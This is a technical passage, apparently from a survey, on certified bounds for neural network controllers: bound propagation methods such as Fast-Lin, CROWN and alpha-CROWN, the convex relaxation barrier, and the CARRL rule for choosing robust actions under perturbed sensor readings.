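The formula also covers perturbation sets of other shapes. If the $p$-norm of the error is at most $\varepsilon$, the amount to subtract is $\varepsilon\|g\|_q$, where the $q$-norm is the dual norm, given by $1/p+1/q=1$. Suppose two position coordinates have coefficients 3 and 4, and $\varepsilon=1$. The amount to subtract is 3 + 4 = 7 for a box, but only $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$ for a disc of radius 1. The bound is therefore tighter when a positioning system guarantees a limit on its total distance error than when it guarantees the same limit for each coordinate separately.

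In the running example, the first neuron has coefficient +1 and takes its lower line, $\alpha x$. The second has coefficient −1 and takes its upper line, $0.25(x+1)$. So

$$Q(x)\ \ge\ (\alpha-0.25)\,x-0.25,$$

and the minimum over $[-1,1]$ is $-0.25-|\alpha-0.25|$.

| Lower slope $\alpha$ of the first neuron | Certified bound for action 1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 |
| 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | −1 |

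A slope of 0.25 gives the same bound as the linear program because it cancels the slope of the second neuron's upper line, so the bound does not depend on $x$.

The lines depend on pre-activation bounds, which the same backward pass can compute by starting from a hidden neuron's pre-activation instead of the Q-value. Each layer requires its own pass back to the input, so the computation grows with the square of the depth, as Salman and colleagues point out. Interval arithmetic amounts to stopping each pass after one layer and setting every lower slope to zero. For the pedestrian network, the full backward passes replace the 139 linear programs with fewer than 100,000 multiplications.

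### Choosing the lower slope

Fast-Lin, the method from *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, makes the two lines parallel for speed by setting $\alpha=s$. The coefficient on $z_j$ is then $s_j\lambda_j$ regardless of the sign of $\lambda_j$, so the lower and upper bounds use the same matrix products and differ only in their constants. In the running example, Fast-Lin's slope is 0.5 and its bound is −0.5, no better than interval arithmetic.

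CROWN, from *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018), lets each neuron have its own lower slope and includes Fast-Lin as a special case. The usual rule picks the slope that leaves the least area between the line and the ReLU. That area is

$$\tfrac12\alpha\,l^2+\tfrac12(1-\alpha)\,u^2 ,$$

which is linear in $\alpha$, so the best value is always at an end: 1 if $u>|l|$ and 0 if $u<|l|$. CROWN also handles smooth activations such as tanh, which many continuous-control policies use in their last layer to keep a torque within range.

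The area rule rates slopes of 0 and 1 equally for the first neuron of the running example, since $l=-1$ and $u=1$. A slope of 0 gives a lower bound of −0.5, and a slope of 1 gives −1, which is worse than interval arithmetic. The rule chooses each neuron's slope separately, but the best slope depends on the rest of the network. It takes little extra computation to calculate the interval bound too and keep the higher of the two.

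*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) treats the slopes as adjustable parameters and improves them by gradient ascent on the bound, clipping each one between 0 and 1. The method is now called α-CROWN. (The paper's formula for the lower bound has a minimum over $\alpha$ where it should have a maximum.) In the running example, the gradient at Fast-Lin's slope of 0.5 is −1, and one step of size 0.25 reaches the best slope. Every slope along the way gives a valid bound, so the procedure can stop at any time.

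According to Salman and colleagues, DeepZ computes the same bounds as Fast-Lin, and DeepPoly the same bounds as CROWN, though the implementations differ.

### Why propagation cannot beat the linear program

Write $Q_{\text{prop}}$ for the propagated bound with any choice of slopes. If both methods use the same pre-activation bounds, then

$$Q_{\text{prop}}\ \le\ Q_{LP}\ \le\ Q_L .$$

The second inequality holds because the linear program is sound, as proved earlier. For the first, any feasible point of the program satisfies $h\ge 0$ and $h\ge z$ at each unstable neuron. Multiplying $h\ge 0$ by $1-\alpha$ and $h\ge z$ by $\alpha$, then adding, gives $h\ge\alpha z$, the lower line. The upper line is already one of the program's constraints.

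Every substitution in the backward pass therefore holds at this point too. Its Q-value is at least $g^{\top}s+d$ for some $s$ in the box, and hence at least $Q_{\text{prop}}$. The bound therefore holds at the program's optimum, which completes the proof.

### Why the best slopes reach the LP value

The link between the two methods is a way of writing the ReLU as a choice of slope:

$$\max(0,z)=\max_{0\le\alpha\le1}\alpha z .$$

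With this, the linear program of the running example and the best propagated bound become

$$Q_{LP}=\min_x\max_\alpha\big[\alpha x-0.25(x+1)\big],\qquad \max_\alpha Q_{\text{prop}}=\max_\alpha\min_x\big[\alpha x-0.25(x+1)\big].$$

Both expressions equal −0.25, even though $\alpha$ can depend on $x$ in the first and must be the same for every $x$ in the second. The bracket is linear in $x$ for fixed $\alpha$ and linear in $\alpha$ for fixed $x$, so by the minimax theorem the order of the minimum and maximum makes no difference.

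In a deeper network, the same swap works one layer at a time, provided the pre-activation bounds are no tighter than those the relaxation implies. Bounds from interval arithmetic or linear propagation always meet this condition.

The slopes are dual variables of the linear program. They already appeared indirectly in the decomposition method of Bunel and colleagues, where the best multipliers were −0.25 and 0.25. The absolute value of the first is the best lower slope for neuron 1, and the second is the slope of neuron 2's upper line.

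In theory the bound can reach the LP value, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that gradient ascent may miss the best slopes. If it does, the bound is looser but still correct.

### Improving the pre-activation bounds as well

Xu and colleagues nevertheless report bounds tighter than those of a linear program. This is consistent with the proof because the two methods end up with different pre-activation bounds.

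The limits $l$ and $u$ must be fixed numbers in a linear program. If they were variables, the slope $u/(u-l)$ would multiply another variable and the program would no longer be linear. In α-CROWN, the slopes in early layers determine the limits in later layers, so gradient-based optimization can tighten those limits along with the final bound.

The third neuron from the previous section, with $z_3=h_1-h_2+0.3$, shows the effect. Suppose an action has the Q-value $-h_3$.

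| Method | Limits on $z_3$ | Lower bound on $-h_3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-Lin throughout | −0.2 to 1.175 | −1.175 |
| Linear program using Fast-Lin's limits | −0.2 to 1.175 | −1.068 |
| Propagation with optimised slopes and limits | 0.05 to 1.05 | −1.05 |
| Linear programs for the limits and the output | 0.05 to 1.05 | −1.05 |
| Exact | 0.3 to 0.8 | −0.8 |

With optimised slopes, we can tell that the third neuron is always on, so it needs no relaxation. The linear program in the second row still uses the triangle relaxation for that neuron.

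Xu and colleagues plot the same pattern for a real network. A linear program built on limits from heuristic slopes at first gives much tighter bounds than propagation with those slopes. After some gradient steps, propagation gives tighter bounds than that linear program. A new linear program built on the improved limits is then slightly tighter still.

So α-CROWN can give a tighter bound than a linear program with loose limits, but not than one whose limits also come from linear programs, because the ordering above makes each of those limits at least as tight as the propagated one at every layer.

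### What the exact optimum gained in practice

*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, which introduced Fast-Lin, reports the largest ε that each method could certify, averaged over 100 images of handwritten digits. On a two-layer network with 20 neurons per layer, Fast-Lin certified 0.0309 and the full LP 0.0319, while the exact answer was 0.0777. With three layers, the figures were 0.0229, 0.0246 and 0.0682. On a two-layer network with 1,024 neurons per layer, linear programming certified an ε about 10% larger than Fast-Lin's, but took 20.8 seconds per image on one processor core instead of 0.16.

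The LP's advantage over Fast-Lin was much larger when the limit was on the Euclidean size of the error. With this limit, the LP certified errors about 50% larger than Fast-Lin did on the two small networks.

These comparisons left open whether solving every linear program exactly would close the gap on larger networks. Salman and colleagues set out to settle this with three methods:

- LP-GREEDY uses propagation with heuristic slopes for everything, and no solver.
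- LP-LAST takes the hidden limits from LP-GREEDY and solves only the final programs exactly.
- LP-ALL solves programs for every hidden limit and for the output, which gives the tightest version of the full LP bound.

They ran these on classifiers for MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). Some networks had between one and nine hidden layers of 500 neurons each, and others were convolutional, with various widths and depths. Some were trained normally, some on adversarial examples, and some to improve an LP-based bound. The 22 CPU-years were spent on around 100 million jobs, most of which took seconds. Some of this computation was avoidable, because the code did not exploit stable neurons.

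The first experiment bounded the robust error, the share of test images that the network gets wrong under the worst allowed perturbation. An attack gives a lower bound on this error, and certificates give an upper bound. The exact search was limited to an hour per image and did not always finish, so some entries are ranges. All three rows are for a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 neurons.

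| Training | ε | Attack (at least) | Exact search | LP-ALL (at most) | LP-GREEDY (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.06% | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Adversarial examples | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| LP-based bound | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

LP-ALL was better than LP-GREEDY every time, but for the first two networks it left about twice as many images in doubt as the exact search did. For the network trained on the bound, all the methods gave nearly the same result, and even LP-GREEDY was within four percentage points of the exact answer.

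The second experiment searched for the largest certifiable ε on ten images per dataset. Two of the ordinarily trained digit classifiers show the range of results:

| Hidden layers | LP-GREEDY | LP-LAST | LP-ALL | Smallest ε at which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 100 neurons | 0.0142 | 0.0151 | 0.0158 | 0.0281 |
| 9 of 500 neurons | 0.0126 | 0.0133 | 0.0168 | 0.0458 |

LP-ALL certified an ε about 12% larger than LP-GREEDY's on the shallow network and 33% larger on the deep one, where loose bounds accumulate over more layers. The attack's ε was 1.5 to 5 times the certified ε across the digit classifiers without bound-based training, and about 1.5 to 2 times for CIFAR-10.

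To save time, the search for LP-LAST and LP-ALL stopped at a resolution of 5% of LP-GREEDY's value, so the small differences in this experiment may be imprecise. For the shallow network trained on adversarial examples, both methods gave values exactly 5% above LP-GREEDY's, which is one step of the search.

Most controllers resemble the shallow network more than the deep one. If the result for image classifiers also holds for controllers, solving all the linear programs would certify a controller against sensor errors perhaps a tenth larger than propagation can. Those errors would still be much smaller than the ones at which attacks begin to succeed.

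### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman and colleagues call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. It applies to any method that replaces each neuron's activation function with a convex region over that neuron's interval $[l,u]$ and finds those intervals in the same way. For ReLU networks, no such method can produce a higher lower bound than LP-ALL.

They also proved that the dual of the original problem, with exact ReLUs instead of triangles, gives the same bound as the linear program. Once the dual variables separate the neurons, each remaining problem minimises a linear function over a single ReLU's graph. A linear function has the same minimum over the graph as over the triangle, so keeping the ReLUs exact does not tighten the bound.

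The barrier therefore limits interval bounds, Fast-Lin, CROWN, α-CROWN and the decomposition solver of Bunel and colleagues. Faster solvers for the triangle program save time but cannot tighten its optimum.

In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trace where α-CROWN loses tightness. The loss arises because a layer's pre-activations can't take every combination of values within their limits. If they could, the best slopes would lose nothing at that layer. In the running example, the pair $(x,\,x-0.5)$ moves along a diagonal segment, but the lines must hold over the whole rectangle around it. That rectangle includes points where the first neuron is off and the second is on, a combination that no $x$ produces.

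The rectangle fits especially badly when the error limit is Euclidean. The corners of a box around a ball in $n$ dimensions are $\sqrt n$ times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, or eight times as far for a layer of 64 neurons. On the 14 image classifiers that Chiu and colleagues tested with Euclidean errors, α-CROWN certified between 0% and 24.5% of images, depending on the classifier. Attacks failed on 47% to 98.5% of images, so up to that many could be robust.

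A method can escape the barrier by considering several neurons together, as multi-neuron relaxations, some cutting planes and semidefinite relaxations do, or by splitting the problem into cases. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) reports that splitting with fast bounds clearly beats a single triangle program, which also took significantly longer. Methods that bound how fast the network's output can change and statistical methods based on random smoothing are also outside the barrier. A method outside the barrier is not necessarily tighter. Salman and colleagues note, for instance, that the triangle is tighter than the semidefinite relaxation when a layer has only one neuron.

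### Running times on GPUs

Xu and colleagues tested propagation inside an exact verifier that divides each problem into many sub-problems, and compared it with a verifier that used linear programs and a similar splitting rule. Dividing the average time by the average number of sub-problems gives a rough cost for each bound:

| CIFAR-10 network | Linear program | Optimised propagation |
|---|---|---|
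| Base (easy problems) | 0.9 s | 0.005 s |
| Wide | 7.3 s | 0.007 s |
| Deep | 7.8 s | 0.057 s |

The propagation figures depend on the GPU handling 200 to 400 sub-problems at once, so a bound computed alone would not be this fast. Current software uses much larger batches. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes evaluating thousands of sub-problems as one set of matrix products, and Li and colleagues report tens of thousands.

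A controller, by contrast, usually needs a few bounds quickly. In tests by Chiu and colleagues, α-CROWN averaged between 1.4 and 11 seconds per image. Those networks are far larger than most controllers, but the gradient steps are slow at any size. For the pedestrian network, the timings by Everett and colleagues imply that Fast-Lin adds about 1.5 ms to each decision. Twenty gradient steps would add at least 30 ms, even if each took no longer than one Fast-Lin pass. That fits in the 100 ms between decisions at ten decisions a second, but not in the 20 ms available at fifty.

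A controller could avoid most of this computation by reusing the slopes from its previous decision. When a new reading moves the box, the controller must recompute the pre-activation bounds, but any slope between 0 and 1 is still valid. If the reading has changed only a little, the old slopes should still be close to the best ones, and one or two gradient steps may be enough.

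## Choosing actions from certified bounds

Lütjens, Everett and How built certified bounds into the controller's choice of action. In their method, CARRL (Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning), the controller computes a certified lower bound on every action's Q-value and takes the action with the highest one:

$$\hat a=\arg\max_a\ \underline Q(\hat s,a).$$

Here $\underline Q$ is a certified lower bound on the Q-value over the perturbation set around the reading $\hat s$, and $\overline Q$ is the matching upper bound. CARRL is added to a trained network without changing its weights. With $\varepsilon=0$, both bounds equal the Q-value, so the controller behaves as it did before CARRL was added.

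Any of the methods described so far can supply the bounds; Lütjens and colleagues used Fast-Lin. Ideally the controller would choose the action with the highest exact worst-case value $Q_L$, which Everett and colleagues call the robust-optimal action. CARRL approximates that choice.

### A certificate for the chosen action

The controller doesn't know the true state $s_0$, so it can't know which action is really best. It can still limit how much worse its own choice might be. Let $a^\circ$ be the best action at $s_0$. Since $s_0$ lies in the perturbation set, the certified bounds hold there:

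$$Q(s_0,a^\circ)\le\max_a\overline Q(\hat s,a),\qquad Q(s_0,\hat a)\ge\underline Q(\hat s,\hat a).$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives the certificate of sub-optimality that Everett and colleagues added in the longer version of the work:

$$0\ \le\ Q(s_0,a^\circ)-Q(s_0,\hat a)\ \le\ \max_a\overline Q(\hat s,a)-\underline Q(\hat s,\hat a).$$

The maximum on the right is the same whichever action the controller takes, so taking the action with the highest lower bound also gives the smallest certificate these bounds allow. Fast-Lin gives the upper bounds with almost no extra computation. With the full LP, the pedestrian network would need 11 more programs per decision, or 150 in all.

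The formula is looser than it has to be, because the maximum includes the chosen action and so compares that action's best case with its own worst case. If the chosen action is the best one, the shortfall is simply zero. It is enough to compare against the others:

$$\max\Big\{0,\ \max_{a\ne\hat a}\overline Q(\hat s,a)-\underline Q(\hat s,\hat a)\Big\}.$$

When this comes to zero, the chosen action is at least as good as every other action at every state in the perturbation set.

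### When a loose bound changes the action

In the running example, action 1 is better than action 2, a constant −0.3, for every possible $x$. The three methods from the previous sections lead to these decisions:

| Method | Bounds on action 1 | Action chosen | Certificate | Certificate against the other action only | Largest real shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 to 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
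| Full LP | −0.25 to 0.75 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fast-Lin | −0.5 to 0.875 | 2 | 1.175 | 1.175 | 0.8 |

With Fast-Lin, the controller rejects action 1 because its lower bound of −0.5 is below −0.3. The certificate is still correct, since the real shortfall never exceeds 0.8. But an ordinary controller would make a better decision. At the reading $x=0$, it would compare 0 with −0.3 and take action 1. A loose bound can thus make a "robust" controller worse than the one it was meant to protect. Here the single α-CROWN step worked out earlier would restore the right choice.

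Whether the action changes depends on how the looseness varies between actions. Write $\delta_a=Q_L(\hat s,a)-\underline Q(\hat s,a)$ for the slack in an action's bound, and $a^*$ for the robust-optimal action. CARRL picks $a^*$ if, for every other action $a$,

$$Q_L(\hat s,a^*)-Q_L(\hat s,a)\ >\ \delta_{a^*}-\delta_a .$$

In the example, the left side is 0.3. Action 2 has no slack, and action 1 has a slack of 0.25 with the LP and 0.5 with Fast-Lin, so only Fast-Lin fails the test. If both actions had a slack of 0.5, Fast-Lin would choose correctly. Even very loose bounds can therefore rank the actions correctly if they are about equally loose for every action.

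Everett and colleagues state that CARRL matches the robust-optimal action if each action's lower bound is the same strictly monotonic function of its exact worst case. The function must also be increasing, since a decreasing one would reverse the ranking. The simplest case is a box in which every neuron is stable, which makes the bounds exact. A controller can check whether the neurons are stable as it runs, but it can't check the general condition without knowing the exact worst cases.

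There is also a limit on the damage. The chosen action's worst case is at least its own lower bound, which is at least the lower bound of $a^*$, so

$$Q_L(\hat s,a^*)-Q_L(\hat s,\hat a)\ \le\ \delta_{a^*}.$$

Fast-Lin's choice in the example lowers the worst case by 0.3, within the limit of 0.5.

Another of their guarantees needs a similar qualification. Suppose one action's Q-value is at most $q$ in at least one possible state, and another action's Q-value is above $q$ in every possible state. The exact rule never takes the first action, although an ordinary Q-network controller might. In the example, the exact rule excludes action 2 because both conditions hold with $q=-0.3$, but CARRL with Fast-Lin takes it. The guarantee holds for CARRL only when the computed lower bound for the better action is above $q$, as the LP's bound of −0.25 is.

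### Fast-Lin against the full LP

Such flips are easy to construct, so Everett and colleagues tested how often they happen on the pedestrian network. One version of the controller used Fast-Lin and the other used the full LP, with code based on an existing implementation of LP-ALL. An attacker falsified the other agent's position by various amounts.

The two versions earned nearly equal rewards. Across 60 episodes, they chose the same action on more than 99% of time steps when the controller's ε was below 0.1 metres, but their choices diverged at larger ε.

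Fast-Lin earned slightly more reward when ε was too small for the attack, and slightly less when ε was too large. Its looser bounds make the controller more cautious, much as a larger ε would, which helps when ε is too small.

Everett and colleagues give no run time for the LP version. If the earlier rough estimate of 27 ms per decision is about right, there is a strong case for using Fast-Lin with this controller, because the LP took more than ten times as long and changed fewer than 1% of actions at small ε.

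The experiment is weak evidence about controllers in general, because it tested one small network on one task, with only two uncertain inputs. The LP's advantage may be larger on deeper networks, as it was in the image-classifier experiments by Salman and colleagues. Some of the agreement between Fast-Lin and the LP is automatic, because both versions turn into the ordinary controller as ε shrinks to zero. Both methods are also approximate, so they can agree on the wrong action, and the experiment did not measure how often either matched the exact worst case.

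Tighter bounds changed the robot's behaviour in at least one case with larger errors. Everett, Habibi and How (2020), in *Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Efficient Partitioning*, used a network of the same size and allowed the other agent's position to be wrong by 0.5 metres in each direction. They tightened CROWN's bounds by dividing the box of possible positions into smaller boxes and bounding each one, concentrating on those that made the overall bound loosest. With the tighter bounds, the robot reached its goal in 7 seconds instead of 9 and still avoided the other agent.

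That is a single illustrated encounter, and the method isn't the full LP, but it fits the earlier result because an error of 0.5 metres is well into the range where the results of Fast-Lin and the LP had begun to differ. Judging by the two experiments, the quality of the bound seems to matter little when ε is small but can matter a good deal when ε is large.

### Results in three simulated tasks

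The clearest results come from the cartpole task, in which a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright and earns one point per time step, up to 200. A small network with two layers of four units scored 200 with clean readings. An attack of size 0.075 on all four inputs cut its average score to 105, and CARRL with $\varepsilon=0.1$ restored it to 200. The pole's angle is measured in radians, so an error of 0.075 is about 4.3 degrees, and the run ends if the pole tilts more than 12 degrees.

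Random noise was harder to undo completely. In the earlier experiments by Lütjens and colleagues, uniform noise of up to 0.25 on every input reduced the cartpole score from 199 to 141, and CARRL with $\varepsilon=0.05$ raised it back to 180.

In the pedestrian task, a robot moving at 1 metre per second can turn up to 30 degrees left or right at each decision. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching its goal and loses 0.25 for a collision. Everett and colleagues averaged results over 100 trials for each of five random seeds. The ordinary controller had many more collisions under larger attacks. CARRL had fewer collisions as ε increased, and its reward rose until ε reached about 0.1 metres. The gain was greatest under the strongest attacks.

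In another experiment, the attacker left the sensors alone and steered the pedestrian at the robot. CARRL's guarantee doesn't cover this, because the sensor readings are correct but the pedestrian behaves differently than in training. Treating the pedestrian's position as uncertain still reduced collisions, because the robot kept a larger distance. The effect on reward was smaller than under sensor attacks.

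The third task was the Atari game Pong, where the input is four greyscale frames of 84 by 84 pixels. The attacker moved the ball's image down by up to seven pixels, which made the ordinary controller place its paddle too low. CARRL recovered much of the lost reward here too. It did so by listing every position the ball could really have (eight images for $\varepsilon=7$), running the network on each, and taking the exact minimum, without any relaxation. The Pong result therefore supports the decision rule but is not evidence about linear bounds on large networks. Listing the cases would be infeasible if the attacker could change each pixel independently.

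The extra computing time was modest on a desktop processor:

| Task | Ordinary decision | Decision with Fast-Lin |
|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 0.24 ms | 0.68 ms |
| Pedestrian avoidance | 0.30 ms | 1.85 ms |

The pedestrian figure has a standard deviation of 1.62 ms, nearly as large as the average of 1.85 ms, so a controller with a strict deadline would need to allow considerably more time than the average. The first implementation was slower, at about 20 ms per decision, because it bounded the 11 actions one after another, while the later one bounds them in parallel.

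In the cartpole and pedestrian tasks, the attacker takes a single gradient step, aiming to make the ordinary controller choose the action that is worst at the true state. This attacker doesn't account for CARRL's rule, and one who did might do more damage. The recovered rewards therefore show only how CARRL handles attacks designed for a different controller.

### Why the controller becomes too cautious

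In all three tasks, reward rose and then fell as $\varepsilon$ increased. Under attack, the best $\varepsilon$ was close to the size of the attack. Under uniform noise in the pedestrian and cartpole tasks, the best $\varepsilon$ was usually smaller than the noise limit, probably because the attack always goes to the edge of the allowed range while most noise falls well inside it. At $\varepsilon=2$ metres, the pedestrian robot ran away from the other agent and never reached its goal.

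Loose bounds explain part of this. For one large box in the pedestrian task, Everett and colleagues exhaustively sampled an action's Q-values and found a minimum of 0.3, while Fast-Lin's lower bound was 0.16. For small boxes, the bound was nearly tight.

But tight bounds don't solve the problem. In Pong, the minimum was exact, and reward still fell once ε exceeded the size of the attack. Lütjens and colleagues similarly argue that the robot could freeze or flee even with perfect Q-values if every action might lead to a collision. They also suspect that errors in the network contribute. A large box contains states that were rare in training, where the Q-values may be badly wrong, and a rule that searches for the lowest value is likely to find those errors.

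The rule is also cautious by design, because it compares the actions' worst cases, which may occur in different states. The action it chooses therefore doesn't always have the smallest maximum regret, which is the most an action's Q-value can fall short of the best action's. In the earlier variant of the example, where action 2 has a constant Q-value of 0.2, CARRL with exact bounds would choose action 2, even though action 2 can fall short by 0.3 (at $x=1$) and action 1 by only 0.2.

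Everett and colleagues propose a variant that also penalises an action for having a wide range of possible Q-values. This reduces sensitivity, but it can make the controller choose an action that is worse for every possible $x$. In the original example, action 1 has a worst case of 0 and a range of 0.5, and action 2 has a worst case of −0.3 and a range of 0. If the penalty is more than 0.6 times the range, the controller prefers action 2.

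A better remedy is to shrink the perturbation set. Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, point out that the imagined worst-case state can be $2\varepsilon$ from the true one, because the reading may be wrong by $\varepsilon$ in one direction and the imagined state may lie $\varepsilon$ beyond it. They use earlier readings to rule some states out. Suppose a robot reads its position as 0 with $\varepsilon=1$, so its true position is in $[-1,1]$. It then moves exactly 1 to the right, into $[0,2]$. If the next reading is 0.2, that reading alone allows $[-0.8,1.2]$. Combining the two intervals leaves $[0,1.2]$, which is 40% narrower than the new reading alone allows.

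This needs a model of how the system's state changes, and the guarantee holds only if the remaining set is certain to contain the true state. For large state spaces, Sun and Zheng replace the exact set with a limited number of states predicted by a second neural network, and these could exclude the true state.

### What the certificate says about reward

*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* reviews CARRL alongside methods that bound the total reward, but CARRL's certificate concerns only the network's Q-values. Everett and colleagues assume that training has produced the optimal Q-function. If the estimates are off by up to $\alpha$, each upper bound rises by $\alpha$ and each lower bound falls by $\alpha$, so the certificate grows by $2\alpha$. CARRL still chooses the same action, because all the lower bounds fall equally.

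Even with perfect Q-values, each certificate covers only one uncertain reading, and the losses can add up over a run. If the certificate never exceeds $c$ at any step, the expected discounted reward is at most

$$c+\gamma c+\gamma^2c+\dots=\frac{c}{1-\gamma}$$

below the optimum. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $c=0.1$, that allows a loss of 10. The pedestrian robot can earn at most 1 in a run, so a seemingly small certificate at each step could guarantee nothing about the whole. Useful guarantees on total reward need other methods.

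### Later tests and extensions

*Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng, 2026) partly tests CARRL's central idea. Sun and Zheng's earlier method used worst-case reasoning both in training and when choosing actions, so nobody could tell which made it robust. The new study trained Q-functions with and without worst-case values in the learning target, then ran each with both the ordinary and the worst-case action rule.

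Most of the protection came from the action rule. Worst-case training targets added a smaller gain in a simple grid world and no measurable gain in a continuous version of it. The grid-world tests used 500 random seeds and attackers trained against the defending controller, some of which also had access to the controller's set of possible states. These attackers are a harder test than the single-gradient-step attack used to test CARRL. The results support adding the rule to an ordinary trained network, as CARRL does. They also confirm that the rule can be too cautious when there is no attack, as it was in the simple grid world.

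On cartpole, Venkatesh and colleagues take the lowest Q-value over 16 points in the box, so their study doesn't test certified bounds. The true minimum may lie between those points, so their estimate can be higher than the true minimum, which a certified lower bound never is. Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison between Fast-Lin and the full LP.

Bounds on every action are also useful for testing a controller offline. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses them to find which actions an attacker could cause. An action is possible only if its upper bound reaches the highest lower bound among all the actions. The test then takes the possible action that the policy rates lowest, moves to the next state and repeats. This follows one trajectory instead of the billions that a full search might need. The total reward along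 this trajectory estimates the reward under attack but doesn't guarantee it, because taking the lowest-rated action at each step need not lead to the lowest total. *CROP* instead calculates how large an error can be before a smoothed policy's action might change, and leaves that action as it is.

Basic CARRL needs a Q-network with a short list of actions. Everett and colleagues suggest extending it to policy networks that output a score, or logit, for each action and convert the scores to probabilities. The controller would take the action whose score has the highest lower bound. They tested only Q-networks, and the extension is flawed because two networks with identical policies can have different worst-case scores and lead to different actions. This can happen because adding the same amount to every action's score in a state leaves the probabilities unchanged, even if the amount varies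 between states. Q-values don't have this problem because their absolute size has a meaning.

Continuous actions are harder because there is no finite list of actions whose bounds can be compared. Everett named them as an open question in 2021. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (2022) combines certified bounds with continuous actions, but during training rather than deployment. It bounds the policy's output with interval arithmetic, then searches that range for the action to which a second network, the critic, assigns the lowest value.

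A critic that takes both the state and the action as inputs would allow something closer to CARRL at run time. The controller could propose a few dozen candidate torques, bound the critic's output over the uncertain state with each torque held fixed, and choose the torque with the highest lower bound. It could then treat the torque as an uncertain input covering its full range, which gives an upper bound on the value of every torque at once. The gap between this upper bound and the chosen torque's lower bound would limit how much better any other torque could be, according to the critic. The computing time would grow with the number of candidates, and the limit would probably be loose because the torque's range is so wide.

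## Tighter relaxations and exact verification

Suppose action 2 in the running example has a constant Q-value of −0.1 instead of −0.3. Action 1 is still better for every $x$, because its exact minimum is 0, but the full LP bound of −0.25 no longer proves it. From the bound alone, you can't tell whether some state in the box reverses the ranking or the bound is too loose.

The quickest check is to run the real network on the input at which the linear program reached its minimum. Here that input is $x=0$, where action 1 has a Q-value of 0, so it is not a counterexample. Many verifiers search more thoroughly with a gradient-based attack before attempting a proof. If the attack also finds no counterexample, the verifier can tighten the relaxation or split the problem into cases.

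### One inequality across two neurons

As $x$ goes from −1 to 1, the two neurons' outputs $(h_1,h_2)$ start at (0, 0), move along to (0.5, 0) and end at (1, 0.5). The smallest convex region around that path is a triangle with those three corners, and one of its sides gives the inequality

$$h_2\le \tfrac12 h_1 .$$

The linear program's optimum, $h_1=0$ and $h_2=0.25$, violates the inequality. Adding it gives $h_1-h_2\ge\tfrac12h_1\ge0$, so the program's minimum rises from −0.25 to the exact value of 0.

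Such an inequality can't come from the triangles, because each triangle covers only one neuron. A relaxation with inequalities like this one is called a multi-neuron relaxation. The inequality is also a cutting plane, meaning that it excludes some of the relaxation's impossible points but no real run of the network.

Good inequalities are hard to find in a real network. A layer of 64 neurons has 2,016 pairs and 41,664 triples, and a group of $k$ unstable neurons can have up to $2^k$ on/off patterns. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, therefore compute such inequalities for only a few neurons. Their method first computes bounds for the whole network with one relaxation per neuron. It then picks a small set of neurons, generates inequalities that link them, recomputes the bounds, and repeats. It picks the neurons using the scoring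 rules that exact verifiers use to decide which neuron to split, because those rules are designed to find the neurons whose relaxations loosen the bounds most.

The bounds are always at least as tight as the single-neuron ones. Shmuel and Katz added the method to Marabou, an exact verifier, and tested it on fully connected classifiers of handwritten digits. The new version solved 49% more problems than basic Marabou and took 17% less time.

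Cutting planes don't always help much. In Chiu and colleagues' tests with Euclidean errors, BICCOS, a verifier that uses cutting planes, certified only one percentage point more of the images than a similar verifier without them, on each of the five classifiers trained without a limit on how fast the output can change.

### Tighter inequalities for a single neuron

There is also slack to remove without linking neurons. Take one neuron with two inputs between 0 and 1,

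$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1).$$

At $x_1=1$, $x_2=0$, the neuron's pre-activation and output are both 0. The pre-activation ranges from −1 to 1, so the triangle allows any output up to 0.5 at this point. It has to, because a pre-activation of 0 is the average of −1 and 1, and the outputs at those two values average 0.5. But those two values come from the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1), whose average is (0.5, 0.5), not (1, 0). If the relaxation accounts for the inputs themselves, the upper limits become $y\le x_1$ and $y\le x_2$, and the output at (1, 0) has to be 0.

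*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) gives every inequality of this kind for a neuron whose inputs lie in a box. Together, these inequalities describe the smallest possible convex region for that neuron, given its weights and input limits. The triangle relaxation can exceed this region by an amount that grows in proportion to the number of inputs.

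The number of inequalities can be absurd. A neuron with 64 inputs may need up to about $6\times10^{19}$ of them. Luckily a solver never has to write them all down. It solves the ordinary triangle program, looks for an inequality that the solution violates, adds it and solves again. Finding the most violated one takes time proportional to the number of inputs. (The Active Set solver from the section on solving the linear program adds parts of this same relaxation.)

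A faster variant, FastC2V, uses the new inequalities inside linear bound propagation. On image classifiers, it certified more images than solving the triangle program exactly could. It can exceed the convex relaxation barrier because that barrier limits only methods that treat each ReLU as a function of one number.

None of this helps in the running example. Each neuron there has a single input, so the smallest region is the triangle again.

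### Semidefinite relaxation

Semidefinite relaxations start from a different description of the ReLU:

$$h\ge 0,\qquad h\ge z,\qquad h(h-z)=0 .$$

The equation requires $h$ to be either 0 or $z$, and the two inequalities make it the larger of the two. The description is exact, but a linear program can't include it because the equation contains products of variables.

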